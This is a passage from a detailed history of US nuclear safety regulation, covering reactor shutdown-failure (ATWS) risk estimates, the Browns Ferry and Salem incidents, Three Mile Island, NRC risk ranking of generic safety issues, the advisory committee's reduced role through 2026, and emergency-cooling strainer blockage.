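The staff published its position in WASH-1270 in September 1973. It argued that shutdown systems had to be extraordinarily reliable because they were needed so often and there would soon be so many reactors. The staff did not claim that the systems were unreliable, only that nobody could show they were reliable enough. The safety objective was no more than one serious accident per million reactor-years, or one every thousand years for an industry of 1,000 reactors. The staff allowed failures to scram to account for only a tenth of that, or one serious accident per ten million reactor-years.

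The staff wanted a second, separate shutdown system in plants whose owners applied for construction permits after October 1976. Owners who had applied since early 1968 would have to make any changes their plants needed to withstand a failure to scram. The committee had agreed to this position in April 1973, which explains why it listed the issue as resolved the following year. But no plant had yet changed its equipment, and the staff and the committee later dropped the requirement for a second system.

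### The arithmetic

The calculation itself is simple:

failures to scram per year = transients per year × chance that shutdown fails on demand

The difficulty was in finding the two numbers on the right. The staff and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, used these:

| | EPRI | WASH-1270 (1973) | NUREG-0460 (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience counted | About 110,000 demands, in power and naval reactors | About 1,600 reactor-years, including naval and other military reactors | Nearly 700 reactor-years, in commercial light-water reactors |
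| Complete failures counted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Failures per million demands, at 50 percent confidence | 3 | 69 | 110 |
| Failures per million demands, at 95 percent confidence | 13 | 160 | 300 |
| Transients per reactor-year | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The staff based their 1978 estimate on one failure, at Kahl, in about 700 reactor-years. A broken system would stay broken until its next monthly test, on average half a month away, or 1/24 of a year. The chance that the system would be broken when a transient occurred was therefore about 1/700 × 1/24, or 60 in a million. Because a single failure is a poor guide to the true rate, the staff also calculated upper limits of 110 in a million at 50 percent confidence and 300 in a million at 95 percent confidence. Their final estimate was 30 in a million, which allowed for some improvement in future systems.

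Multiplying by the number of transients gives:

- WASH-1270: 1 × 69 = 69 per million reactor-years, or about one in 14,500.
- NUREG-0460: 6 × 30 = 180 per million, which the staff rounded to 200, or one in 5,000.
- EPRI: 3 × 3 = 9 per million, or about one in 110,000.

At the rate the staff estimated in 1978, a hundred reactors would have one such event about every fifty years. By then the staff had relaxed the objective to one event per million reactor-years, partly because it now counted any event that exceeded some cautious limits, including many that would not harm the public. The estimated rate was still 200 times the objective.

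### Why the answers differed

Most of the gap came from three judgements about what to count.

About 75,000 of EPRI's 110,000 demands were scrams in naval reactors. EPRI had inferred the naval figure from conversations with people who knew the navy's practice. NRC staff reviewed the design and operation of the naval systems with navy personnel and thought EPRI had misread the record. They also argued that a public decision should not depend on classified data that outsiders could not check, which seems right. The staff had themselves counted about 1,000 years of naval experience in 1973, but only to show that the evidence was inadequate even on generous assumptions.

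EPRI also left out the Kahl failure, because the manufacturer had corrected the process that caused it. The staff replied with the example of a system that can fail in ten ways, each of which happens once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably turn up within the first 1,000 reactor-years, but correcting it lowers the total failure rate by only 10 percent. Nobody knew how many other ways a shutdown system could fail, so the effect of the manufacturer's correction on the total failure rate was unknown too.

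Plants recorded about ten transients a year in their first five years, about six of which would have been serious if the rods had failed. EPRI expected plants to improve and used three, while the staff used the recorded rate. EPRI turned out to be right, but only years later.

The manufacturers added that no failure of the rods or their drive mechanisms had ever come close to preventing a scram, and concluded that any weakness must be in the electrical equipment. NRC staff accepted the record but thought it covered too little operating experience to support that conclusion, since it was consistent both with very reliable rods and with rods no more reliable than the relays. They assigned the mechanical and electrical parts of the system about the same failure rate.

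More operating experience could not have settled this in time. To be 50 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in a million demands, an analyst needs about 700,000 demands without a failure. With monthly tests, that would take 58,000 reactor-years, and the industry had 700. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 250,000 reactor-years.

The two sides were closer than their language suggests. The staff found that EPRI had made a factor-of-two error, and after they corrected it, their own working figure was only five times EPRI's. Even EPRI's uncorrected figures put the frequency at nine times the staff's new objective, although this was an upper estimate because the data contained no failures. A good part of the dispute was about how safe reactors needed to be, which could not be settled with data on relays.

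### Ten years of studies

Each exchange took about two years. In a presentation to NRC staff, GE (1978) listed the staff's requests beside its own replies. It answered a 1969 request in March 1971, WASH-1270 in June 1975, and the staff's 1975 review of GE's methods in June and September 1976. In March 1977, EPRI's magazine ran an article called "ATWS—Impact of a Nonproblem", using the abbreviation for "anticipated transients without scram". A later article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, *Anticipated transients without scram*, argued that the accident was an insignificant part of the total risk, even under models that predicted significantly more failures than had occurred.

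By 1979 Hanauer was on the NRC staff and had helped manage the issue from both sides. In *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?* (Hanauer, 1979), he wrote that resolution had "seemed assured several times". The staff had just given up its numerical objective. A review group had found that the NRC's main study of reactor risk greatly understated its uncertainty, and a committee of senior staff had criticised the heavy use of probabilities for such rare failures. The staff now planned to choose changes by engineering judgement. They were ready to go ahead with changes to boiling-water reactors, but the accident at Three Mile Island that March made them reconsider what pressurised-water reactors needed.

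### Browns Ferry and Salem

On 28 June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were shutting down Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor, for a planned outage. They had lowered the power to about 35 percent when they started a manual scram. Of the 185 control rods, 76 did not go all the way in. A second attempt six minutes later left 59 partly out, and a third left 47. A fourth scram, about 14 minutes after the first, inserted the remaining rods.

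Each rod in such a reactor has its own hydraulic piston, which has to push water out as the rod moves. At Browns Ferry, half the pistons emptied into one set of pipes and half into another. Investigators never proved what went wrong, but the usual explanation is that one set was already partly full, leaving too little room for the water from its pistons. Well over half the rods went in at the first attempt, but those still out were mostly on one side of the core, where fission continued.

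The manufacturers had been right that individual drive mechanisms were sturdy, but they had paid less attention to what the mechanisms shared. The failure showed that rods could fail together from a common cause, although it happened at reduced power during a planned shutdown and so provides little evidence of how a plant would cope with a real transient.

On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, low water in a steam generator triggered an automatic shutdown signal to Unit 1's two electrical trip breakers. Opening either breaker would have released the control rods, but neither opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand less than half a minute later. The next day, NRC inspectors discovered that the same thing had happened on 22 February. Operators had shut the reactor down by hand that time too, then restarted it without noticing that the breakers had failed. Poor maintenance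 had let the lubricant in both breakers turn sticky.

There was no damage, partly because the reactor was at low power and the operators were standing at the right panel. Afterwards, NRC staff estimated that Westinghouse's shutdown systems would fail about 200 times in a million demands. This was twice the top of their 1978 range of 10 to 100 in a million, and more than sixty times EPRI's estimate.

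### The 1984 rule

The NRC had published two proposed rules for comment in November 1981, along with a third from a group of utilities. The NRC staff wanted each owner to prove by analysis that its plant could survive a failure to scram. Joseph Hendrie, a former chairman of the NRC, proposed a programme to keep shutdown systems reliable and some new equipment. The utilities preferred a fixed list of equipment for each manufacturer's reactors. Of the 39 comments, 31 came from utilities, and the most common view was that no rule was necessary.

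After Salem, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) recommended the utilities' approach with some additions. The alternative was to leave the regulations alone and order changes at individual plants where necessary. Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, thought a rule would take less effort because all the plants shared the weakness. However, a fixed list ignored differences between plants and discouraged owners from finding better solutions. The staff estimated the cost at $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant.

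The NRC published the final rule, section 50.62 of its regulations, on 26 June 1984. It required:

- in all pressurised-water reactors, equipment independent of the normal shutdown system that starts the auxiliary feedwater and stops the turbine, so that the steam generators take longer to boil dry;
- in those made by Babcock and Wilcox and by Combustion Engineering, a second scram system of a different design as well;
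- in boiling-water reactors, an alternative way to trigger the rods, a minimum capacity for injecting boron, and an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core, which cuts the power to about 30 percent within a minute or so.

The rule specified what owners had to install, so they no longer had to agree with the staff on an exact failure rate. Cost still limited what the rule required. Large automatic boron systems would have cut the remaining risk at existing boiling-water reactors by about a factor of seven, but the staff did not think them worth roughly $24 million per plant. Most of those plants would still depend on operators acting within minutes. Minogue's paper also proposed a second scram system for Westinghouse reactors, the type that had failed at Salem, but the rule does not require one.

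In its 2003 review, the NRC judged the rule effective. There had been no complete failure of a shutdown system since 1984, and automatic scrams had fallen from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to about 0.5 since 1997. Lochbaum called the rule "too little, too late". He argued that scrams became rarer because owners fixed ordinary faults, and that the bulletins the NRC issued after Browns Ferry and Salem improved reliability more than the rule did. In 2015 he had been less critical, writing that the same changes "would have been great" ten years earlier.

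He is probably right that the rule was not the main reason for the decline in scrams. But most of the equipment it requires is for cases where the rods fail, and no such case has tested it. The uncertainty is also still large, with NRC estimates for shutdown systems ranging from about 2 to 57 failures per million demands. New fuel designed for longer cycles can also weaken the effect that limits pressure in a pressurised-water reactor. In NRC's *ACRS Comments on Draft Report* (2001), the committee agreed with the review's general conclusions and recommended that the staff consider this accident whenever they review fuel changes or power increases.

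### How plants got licences in the meantime

Lochbaum quotes Okrent's complaint that throughout these years reactors "continued to be designed and receive construction permits" without equipment to cope with a failure to scram. The regulations allowed this if there was reasonable assurance that someone would resolve the open questions before the plant was finished. The Supreme Court had approved this approach in 1961 in a case about the breeder reactor near Detroit.

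For plants already running, the staff argued that there were few reactors and the time involved was short. Hanauer wrote in 1979 that the risk had so far been "acceptably small" but could become unacceptable in the future. One NRC paper listed the argument that operating plants were too few to add much to the risk of a much larger industry. It also listed a counterargument, the wish to keep all plants about equally safe.

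In 1978 the NRC staff estimated a chance of about 1 percent that a failure to scram would melt a core somewhere in the next three years, about the same as the chance from all other causes combined. The estimate assumed that owners would make certain changes by 1980 or 1981. In February 1980 the NRC had to issue an order to press owners to make one of these changes, installing the automatic pump trip for boiling-water reactors.

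Three decisions in 1977 and 1978 set out what the staff had to show before a plant could have its licence.

On 23 November 1977 an appeal board, which reviewed the decisions of licensing boards, ruled on Gulf States Utilities' application for two reactors at its River Bend site. The board required the staff's safety evaluation to explain, in a way the public could follow, each significant generic issue, its effect on the plant, and either its solution or the programme for finding one. An intervenor who wanted to contest such an issue had to show that it was connected to that plant in particular, not just that it mattered for plants in general.

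**North Anna.** In 1978 an appeal board considered operating licences for two reactors in Virginia. It reviewed generic issues on its own initiative, though no party had contested them. The staff had a harder case to make than in River Bend, because they could not say that a solution would arrive before operation when a plant was about to start. The board asked only whether the staff had dealt with the issues in an "at least plausible" way. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reply Brief, Amicus Curiae*, it also ordered the staff to give "a full and detailed explanation" of why the units could run while the studies continued.

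**Yellow Creek.** Later that year a licensing board considered a construction permit for two reactors that the Tennessee Valley Authority wanted to build. It listed seven grounds on which the staff could go ahead despite an open issue:

- The staff has resolved the problem for this reactor.
- It can reasonably expect a solution before the plant operates.
- The problem will not affect safety until the plant has run for years, and there will be other ways to avoid undue risk.
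- The staff believes current standards are adequate but wants studies to confirm it.
- The problem is so unlikely that it counts as incredible.
- The work is only meant to clear up confusing, conflicting or impractical requirements.
- The present criteria are adequate but could be better.

These reasons are very different. An embrittled pressure vessel fits the third reason, because the damage takes decades. For failure to scram, the industry would have chosen the fifth. The staff used the second and added that a disaster was unlikely. But the staff had also expected a solution in 1973, so by 1978 the second reason was not a strong one.

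The board stated that it had not independently checked the staff's description of the problems, the plans for solving them, or whether the grounds for licensing were correct. It did notice that the staff had not explained what an anticipated transient without scram was. Nobody was contesting the permit, so the board took the definition from WASH-1270 and considered the requirement met. NUREG-0460 had come out that April and put the number of transients at six times what WASH-1270 had assumed.

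### Did the word "generic" remove questions from every hearing?

In the subtitle of his 1980 law journal note, *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, Kevin Clancy asked whether the process was a "nuclear shell game". An intervenor could not challenge the regulations in a licensing hearing, and could raise a generic issue only by showing that it mattered especially at that plant. A defect that affected every plant equally would fail this test everywhere, however serious it was. In *Minnesota v. NRC* (1979), a case about spent fuel storage, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia accepted that the agency could leave common questions to generic proceedings. Meanwhile construction continued, and the more a utility had spent, the harder it would be to refuse the operating licence.

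Clancy gave an example from Three Mile Island. Before the plant's second reactor began commercial operation, the committee recommended more study of the causes and likely course of various accidents. The staff took the matter out of the licensing review by calling it generic.

The first of two good replies is that a three-person licensing board, looking at one plant, would have been no better able to decide the question. It would have had the same evidence as everyone else, which was 700 reactor-years of experience and a single failure. Different boards would probably have reached different answers for nearly identical reactors, as the commission had feared would happen with emergency cooling. Intervenors did raise failure to scram at some hearings, and Minogue's paper cited the staff time this took as a reason to have a rule.

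The other reply is that "reasonable assurance" never meant certainty. If every open question could stop a licence, an agency could not study a problem without shutting down the industry. The courts had held that the NRC did not have to speculate about dangers beyond current data, and they declined to presume that it would approve a plant just because a utility had already built it. Hendrie told Congress that protection was adequate if a technology added very little to the risks people already faced and was no riskier than the alternatives.

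Both replies justify making one decision for all plants, but not taking so long to make it. For emergency cooling, the commission set interim limits within months and opened a public hearing half a year later. For failure to scram, the staff announced a position in 1973, but the NRC did not publish proposed rules until November 1981. During those eight years, if a licensing board turned away an intervenor because the issue was generic, the intervenor had no generic hearing to go to.

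## Three Mile Island and the ranking of issues by risk

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 began with a loss of feedwater, one of the ordinary disturbances that made failure to shut down so worrying. The control rods went in as they should, but a valve stuck open, and for more than two hours the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. The core of Unit 2 partly melted. Several people had warned about parts of this problem. The staff had set one warning aside as generic, with no date for acting on it, and nobody had recognised that the others were generic. The accident left the NRC with many new issues, which it began to rank by estimated risk.

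### How a small leak damaged the core

Clancy's law journal note, *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, describes how the accident unfolded. When the feedwater stopped, the pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stayed open for two hours and twenty minutes. The backup feedwater did not reach the steam generators for the first eight minutes, until the operators found and opened valves that had been shut in its pipes.

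The operators took much longer to discover the open relief valve because a light on the control panel misled them. The light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. The utility had installed the light after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier. Another instrument seemed to show plenty of water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

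A relief valve stuck open is a small loss-of-coolant accident. The NRC focused its reviews on the largest breaks because it assumed that a plant able to cope with those could also cope with smaller ones. That was probably right about the emergency cooling pumps, but a slow leak gave operators time to misread their instruments and turn the pumps down.

The rules also kept reviewers from looking closely at the relief valve or at the block valve, which operators could close if the relief valve stuck open. Applicants had to show that a plant could withstand one failure at a time, and the strictest requirements applied only to "safety-related" equipment. The relief valve did not count as safety-related because operators could close the block valve, and the block valve did not count because the relief valve was there to hold the pressure.

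### The warnings

The committee gave the broadest warning, which the staff set aside as generic. In 1976, while reviewing Unit 2 for its operating licence, the committee asked for further evaluation of possible accidents, including improbable ones. It had made the same recommendation in at least one other review. Unit 2 received its licence two years later with the issue still unresolved.

In 1977 a consultant to the committee suggested that a small break might behave differently from a large one. Nobody treated the consultant's report as identifying a generic problem, so it never reached the NRC.

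The most specific warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators interrupted the emergency injection of water, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did later. Several people noticed the danger:

- A senior engineer at Babcock and Wilcox asked the company to give operators more precise instructions, thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The company did not do so.
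- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority sent the company a similar concern in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply and never told its other customers.
- An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest his own office, then took the matter to two of the commissioners. They met him a week before the accident.

The NRC published an account of Davis-Besse under the heading of valve malfunctions, but didn't mention that the operators had interrupted the injection. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for having no systematic way to search operating reports for generic problems.

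The committee's request was so broad that a study might never have examined this valve. Clancy also doubted that a stronger warning from the committee would have had much effect, because it could only advise. The failure to act on the Davis-Besse warnings is harder to excuse, because they concerned a particular mistake that operators had already made, and better instructions would have cost very little.

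### What the President's Commission said about "generic"

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident. The commission found that once the NRC called a problem generic, the agency could finish licensing a plant without solving it. It also found that the NRC had a history of leaving such problems open for years, and gave the failure of a reactor to shut down as an example.

This criticism was fair, although small leaks and stuck valves really were generic issues. A licensing board in Pennsylvania would have been an odd place to settle them for every plant. Calling the committee's request generic did harm because it moved the question from a review that had to end with a decision to a programme with no firm deadline. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, nobody recognised the problem as generic, so the operators of similar plants did not hear about it in time.

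The NRC had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but industry opposition delayed the requirement. The committee nevertheless listed instruments for following an accident as resolved in February 1977. At Three Mile Island, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, and the commission found that this added to the operators' confusion.

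The President's Commission wanted the NRC to set deadlines for resolving generic issues and to use rulemaking for those that kept coming up in licensing. Plants already running would have special safeguards, where necessary, until a rule was ready. The commission also wanted to strengthen the advisory committee. Members would no longer have to review every application. The committee could start a rulemaking on any generic safety issue it identified, though it would not decide the outcome, and the agency would have to respond formally to its submissions.

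### The Action Plan and the old issues

In 1980 the NRC collected its own response in the TMI Action Plan, and a second document specified which items owners had to carry out. Some items dealt directly with the accident, such as a reliable indication of whether a relief valve is open, better operator training, and a new NRC office to analyse operating experience. Others went further, including one that called for a rulemaking on badly damaged cores, which was close to what the committee had wanted in its withheld letter of 1966.

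The NRC keeps a table of issues that led to new requirements or guidance, and more than fifty of its entries come from the Action Plan. The plan dealt with control rooms, staffing, procedures and emergency planning, which had received much less attention in the 1970s than pipes and pressure vessels.

The same staff handled both the work arising from the accident and the older issues, so work on most other generic issues had stopped by mid-1980. Putting the accident first was sensible, but the older issues were no less dangerous than before, and the NRC had no good way to compare them with the new ones.

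### Ranking by estimated risk

The staff had tried several ways of sorting generic issues since introducing categories A to D in 1977. The latest, from early 1979, gave each issue points for its importance to safety and the environment, its effect on licensing, the pressure of deadlines, and whether existing plants would need changes. According to the NRC's history of the programme, the staff decided after the accident that this method was too subjective. They developed the new ranking method in response to an item in the Action Plan that called for a plan to resolve safety issues early. They sent the commissioners a first version in 1981 and a refined one in April 1983, which the commissioners approved that December.

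The method relied on probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each would happen. The NRC's main study of this kind, the Rasmussen report of 1975, had lost much of its authority after a review group criticised it. But the group's chairman, Harold Lewis, told Congress that credible calculations were often sounder than "that elusive item known as 'engineering judgment'". Ranking also requires less accurate estimates. If analysts overestimate every risk by the same factor, they will misjudge how safe a plant is but still put the issues in the right order.

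From 1983 to 1999 each issue went through up to six stages:

1. **Identification.** The staff, the committee or someone else proposed an issue.
2. **Prioritisation.** Analysts estimated the risk and the cost of a solution, and gave the issue a rank.
3. **Resolution.** The staff studied the issue, and the NRC decided what change, if any, to make to its requirements or guidance.
4. **Imposition.** Each affected owner committed itself to a schedule.
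5. **Implementation.** Owners changed their plants or procedures and certified in writing that they had finished.
6. **Verification.** The NRC checked the work.

The NRC did not rank issues that needed immediate action, and usually dealt with them by bulletin or order. It also did not rank unresolved safety issues, because they already had high priority. The last three stages improved on the lists of the 1970s because the NRC now tracked what owners did after an issue was resolved.

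### The four ranks and a worked example

The ranks were HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW and DROP. For the frequency of core melts at a single reactor, the original thresholds were:

| Core melts from the issue, per reactor-year | Minimum rank | What the rank meant |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | HIGH | Work towards the earliest practical resolution |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | MEDIUM | Work on it when this did not delay HIGH issues |
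| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | LOW | No further work, though the staff later reviewed these issues periodically |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | DROP | No further work |

An issue also ranked HIGH if it added more than 5 core melts in 10,000 years across all the affected reactors together. Similar thresholds applied to the radiation dose to the public.

Suppose a faulty type of valve would cause 6 core melts per million reactor-years. That is below the single-reactor line of 1 in 100,000, so the issue ranks at least MEDIUM. But if 90 reactors have the valve, the total is

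90 × 6/1,000,000 = 5.4 in 10,000 per year

or about one melt every 1,850 years. This is above the fleet line of 5 in 10,000, so the issue ranks HIGH. With 83 reactors the total would be 4.98 in 10,000, just under the line.

If 90 reviewers had each assessed one plant against the single-reactor line, they would all have correctly ranked the valve below HIGH. The fleet line is the clearest improvement in the method because it accounts for the combined risk across plants, which no individual licence review could have found.

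Cost came in through a ratio:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

C is the total cost of developing and carrying out a solution, N is the number of reactors, F is the reduction in accidents per reactor-year, T is the average number of years the plants have left, and D is the dose to the public from one accident, measured in person-rem (the sum of the doses of everyone exposed). R is the cost of preventing one person-rem.

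To continue the example, suppose that replacing the valve removes the whole risk, that the plants have 25 years left on average, and that an accident would give the public a million person-rem. The bottom line of the formula is then 90 × 0.000006 × 25 × 1,000,000, or 13,500 person-rem. If the new valve costs $200,000 per plant and the NRC's own work costs $1 million, the total is $19 million, and R is about $1,400. If every plant also has to shut down for one extra day, at the NRC's standard figure of $300,000 for replacement power, the total rises to $46 million and R to about $3,400. (Analysts could also subtract the value of the plant damage avoided, which this example leaves out.)

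This difference could change the valve's rank under later rules. In 1993 the staff raised the risk thresholds, so a single reactor's risk had to be above 1 in 10,000 for an automatic HIGH. Below that, the rank depended partly on R. In September 1995 the dividing line doubled to $2,000 per person-rem. On the single-reactor scale, the valve would then rank MEDIUM without the extra day of shutdown and LOW with it. It might still have ranked higher, because the staff also had to consider the total for all plants when an issue affected more than 30.

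Analysts used rough inputs, generally assuming the same imaginary site for every plant, with 340 people per square mile, weather data from Moline, Illinois, and no evacuation. They estimated each issue's risk separately, although several issues could contribute to the same accident. The estimated risks of issues involving human error could add up to twice the total risk from human error. The NRC acknowledged that the method was "neither rigorous nor precise", and partly because of this it set the HIGH and LOW thresholds a factor of 100 apart. The staff could also change a rank if, for example, experts seriously disagreed or a solution would become much more expensive after construction. When they had great doubt, they generally chose the highest reasonable rank.

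The method would have handled the valve failure at Three Mile Island better than the operators' errors. With nine failures on record, analysts could have estimated how often a relief valve stuck open. They would have found it much harder to estimate how often operators would misunderstand what was happening and turn down the cooling. The reliability of relief and block valves later became a generic issue of its own and led to new requirements or guidance.

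### The backfit test

A HIGH rank only meant that the staff should work on an issue. To require changes at existing plants, the NRC also had to apply the backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. A change had to increase protection substantially and by enough to justify its cost, unless it was needed for adequate protection of the public. The staff had to analyse nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation exposure of workers, the cost of installation and lost operating time, and the danger of making the plant more complicated.

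The President's Commission had instead proposed a presumption in favour of safety improvements unless the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. It also complained that the NRC usually did not check systematically whether new guidance should apply to older plants. For instance, the NRC's 1975 review plan called for more than one kind of signal to be able to seal off the containment, but the agency did not apply this to Unit 2, which already had its construction permit. During the accident the containment stayed open for several hours, until the pressure inside rose far enough to close it. The delay made little difference to the release of radioactivity, which was small.

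The two approaches will usually lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but evidence about rare accidents seldom is. When the benefit of a change is uncertain, the backfit rule favours leaving the plant alone, whereas the commission's proposal would have favoured making the change. The backfit rule protected owners from repeated small requirements, some of which might have made plants harder to run safely. It also meant that an issue could rank HIGH, be studied for years, and lead to no change at any existing plant.

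### About 836 issues

The NRC processed about 836 issues between 1983 and 1999. They included items from the Action Plan and the older task lists, issues about human error, and issues that arose from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The NRC's table of issues that led to requirements or guidance has about 140 entries, including some from after 1999. Some entries combine several issues, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but many of the 836 clearly ended without a new requirement. This was partly intended, since one purpose of the programme was to drop issues that did not matter much.

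Critics complained that the NRC took too long to resolve issues. *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, the NRC's running report on the programme, describes the staff's evaluations as timely, and according to the agency's account of its procedures, the resolution stage takes between several months and a few years. But the Project on Government Oversight found high-priority issues that had been open for nearly twenty years, and the issue of blocked cooling-water strainers took even longer. Both descriptions can be right, because most issues were easy and moved quickly, while a few hard ones took much longer. The NRC's figure also leaves out the time owners took to change their plants.

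Plant owners, by contrast, had long complained that the NRC asked for too much, and the staff came to partly agree. In 1993 the staff raised the thresholds because the old ones contained "apparently excessive" margins and led to work that did not make plants safer. The programme also had a separate class for existing requirements that the NRC might relax to save owners money without changing risk much.

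### The programme and the committee in 2026

The NRC stopped using the four ranks for new issues in June 1999. It now screens each proposed issue and treats any that it accepts as highly significant. Since 2015 the process has had three stages: screening, assessment, and implementation by the responsible office. Two issues in the NRC's table are still open, both at the implementation stage. One concerns new estimates of earthquake hazards in the central and eastern United States, and the other flooding if a dam fails upstream of a plant.

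New reactor designs now face a stricter test than Unit 2 did. Applicants for design certification or a combined construction and operating licence must propose technical solutions to the relevant unresolved safety issues and to those ranked HIGH or MEDIUM, rather than leave them to the generic programme. However, the legal duty to send Congress an annual report on unresolved safety issues ended in December 1999, as part of a general reduction in federal reporting.

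The committee's role has changed more. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, cut the committee's functions and personnel to the statutory minimum. It also requires the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025). Later that year the committee told the NRC chairman that it would no longer start reviews on its own initiative or review safety research, and that it would review licence amendments and renewals only if the commissioners asked.

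Emche and colleagues, writing for a group that promotes advanced reactors, had interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, commissioners and staff. Most wanted the committee to concentrate on safety-related issues and finish its reviews sooner, but the interviewees overwhelmingly thought it could be a valuable part of the process. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Government Executive (2025) that the cuts made little sense because the committee had just added members and expertise to deal with new kinds of reactor.

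In July 2026 the committee was still advising on rules that apply to many plants. It wrote to the NRC's chairman about the proposed overhaul of reactor licensing in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). In October it reported on four gas-cooled reactors planned at Long Mott in Texas. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), the committee reviewed only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" topics in that application.

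In November the NRC announced a direct final rule to put the committee's narrower role into its regulations. An agency issues such a rule without first publishing a proposal, and normally withdraws it if it receives significant objections. The comment period runs until 17 December. The release, published by Newsroom America as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), presents the change as a way to focus the committee on new designs and emerging safety issues, and quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support. In March, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* had listed the rule more bluntly as a "rescission" of the committee's functions. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review.

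By law the committee still advises on the hazards of existing reactors, and the NRC can ask it about a generic issue at any time. But the committee wrote its 1965 letter on pressure vessels because its own members were worried, while the industry thought the question was academic. Today it would normally need the commissioners to ask for such a review.

*Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the Office of Rep. Harshbarger, describes a bill in Congress that would go further by letting the NRC decide which licence applications the committee reviews. The President's Commission also wanted to end the mandatory review of every application, but it would have let the committee itself choose which ones to review and start rulemakings on generic issues.

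## Blocked cooling-water strainers: an issue closed and reopened

In 1972 the committee listed the inlet pressure of the emergency cooling pumps as resolved. In 1979 the NRC took up the wider question as unresolved safety issue A-43. The danger was that debris from a pipe break would clog the strainers in front of the pumps and cut off the water that cools the core. The NRC closed the issue in 1985, reopened it in 1996 as Generic Safety Issue 191, and closed it again in 2019. Engineers kept finding more debris, or more troublesome debris, than the last decision had allowed for. When the NRC decided on changes, owners took years to make them, and confirming that they worked took longer still.

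### How debris starves a pump

In a pressurised-water reactor, the emergency pumps first draw clean, cool water from a large tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to the sump, where water from the break collects, and recirculate that water. In a boiling-water reactor, they draw from the large pool in the containment. Strainers in front of the pumps keep debris out.

NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Potential Impact of Debris Blockage on Emergency Recirculation* (2004) describes how debris could block a sump strainer after a pipe break. The jet from the broken pipe tears off insulation, paint and bits of concrete. Water from the break and the containment sprays washes some of this debris into the sump, and the pumps pull it onto the strainer. There it forms a mat that traps more debris. As the mat thickens, the pressure drop across it can grow until the pumps no longer get the inlet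 pressure they need.

A centrifugal pump cannot suck water in, so something has to push the water into it. If the pressure at the inlet is too low, the water boils inside the pump. The bubbles then collapse violently as the pressure rises again. This is cavitation, which reduces the flow and can damage the pump. Engineers express the pressure available to prevent it in feet of water and call it the available net positive suction head. NRC's *The Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Reactor Safety Analysis* gives the formula:

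available suction head = h<sub>atm</sub> + h<sub>static</sub> − h<sub>loss</sub> − h<sub>vp</sub>

Here h<sub>atm</sub> is the pressure of the air and steam on the water's surface, h<sub>static</sub> is the height of that surface above the pump, h<sub>loss</sub> is the pressure lost as the water flows through the strainer and pipes, and h<sub>vp</sub> is the pressure at which the water would boil at its current temperature. The pump's manufacturer finds by testing how much suction head the pump needs to work properly.

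Suppose the water surface is 20 feet above the pump, friction in the pipes reduces the head by 3 feet, and the pump needs 15 feet. The water is at 212°F and the containment is at normal atmospheric pressure, so the containment pressure and vapor pressure terms are both about 35 feet and cancel out.

| Feet of water | Clean strainer | Some debris | Heavy debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the surface | 35 | 35 | 35 |
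| Height of the water | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Loss in the pipes | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Loss across the strainer | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Vapour pressure | −35 | −35 | −35 |
| Available suction head | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Margin over the 15 feet needed | 2 | 1 | −2 |

A pressure drop of four feet of water across the strainer (less than 2 pounds per square inch) is enough to make this pump cavitate. If the water cooled to 160°F, its vapour pressure would fall to about 11 feet, and the pump would have plenty of margin even with heavy debris. The danger is therefore greatest soon after the pumps switch to the sump, when the water is usually hottest.

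### Safety Guide 1 and the half-blocked screen

In the late 1960s the committee noticed that some boiling-water reactors relied on the accident to supply part of the suction head, since steam from the break would raise the containment pressure and help push water into the pumps. But if the containment leaked, the plant might lose its emergency cooling as well. Safety Guide 1, issued in November 1970, advised designers to assume the hottest water they expected and no rise in containment pressure.

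Price introduced these non-binding guides in a memorandum, AEC's *Issuance of Safety Guides*, explaining that they would be quicker to issue than regulations and that the committee would agree to their technical content. Safety Guide 1 dealt with two terms in the formula, h<sub>atm</sub> and h<sub>vp</sub>, but gave no advice about debris, which increases h<sub>loss</sub>.

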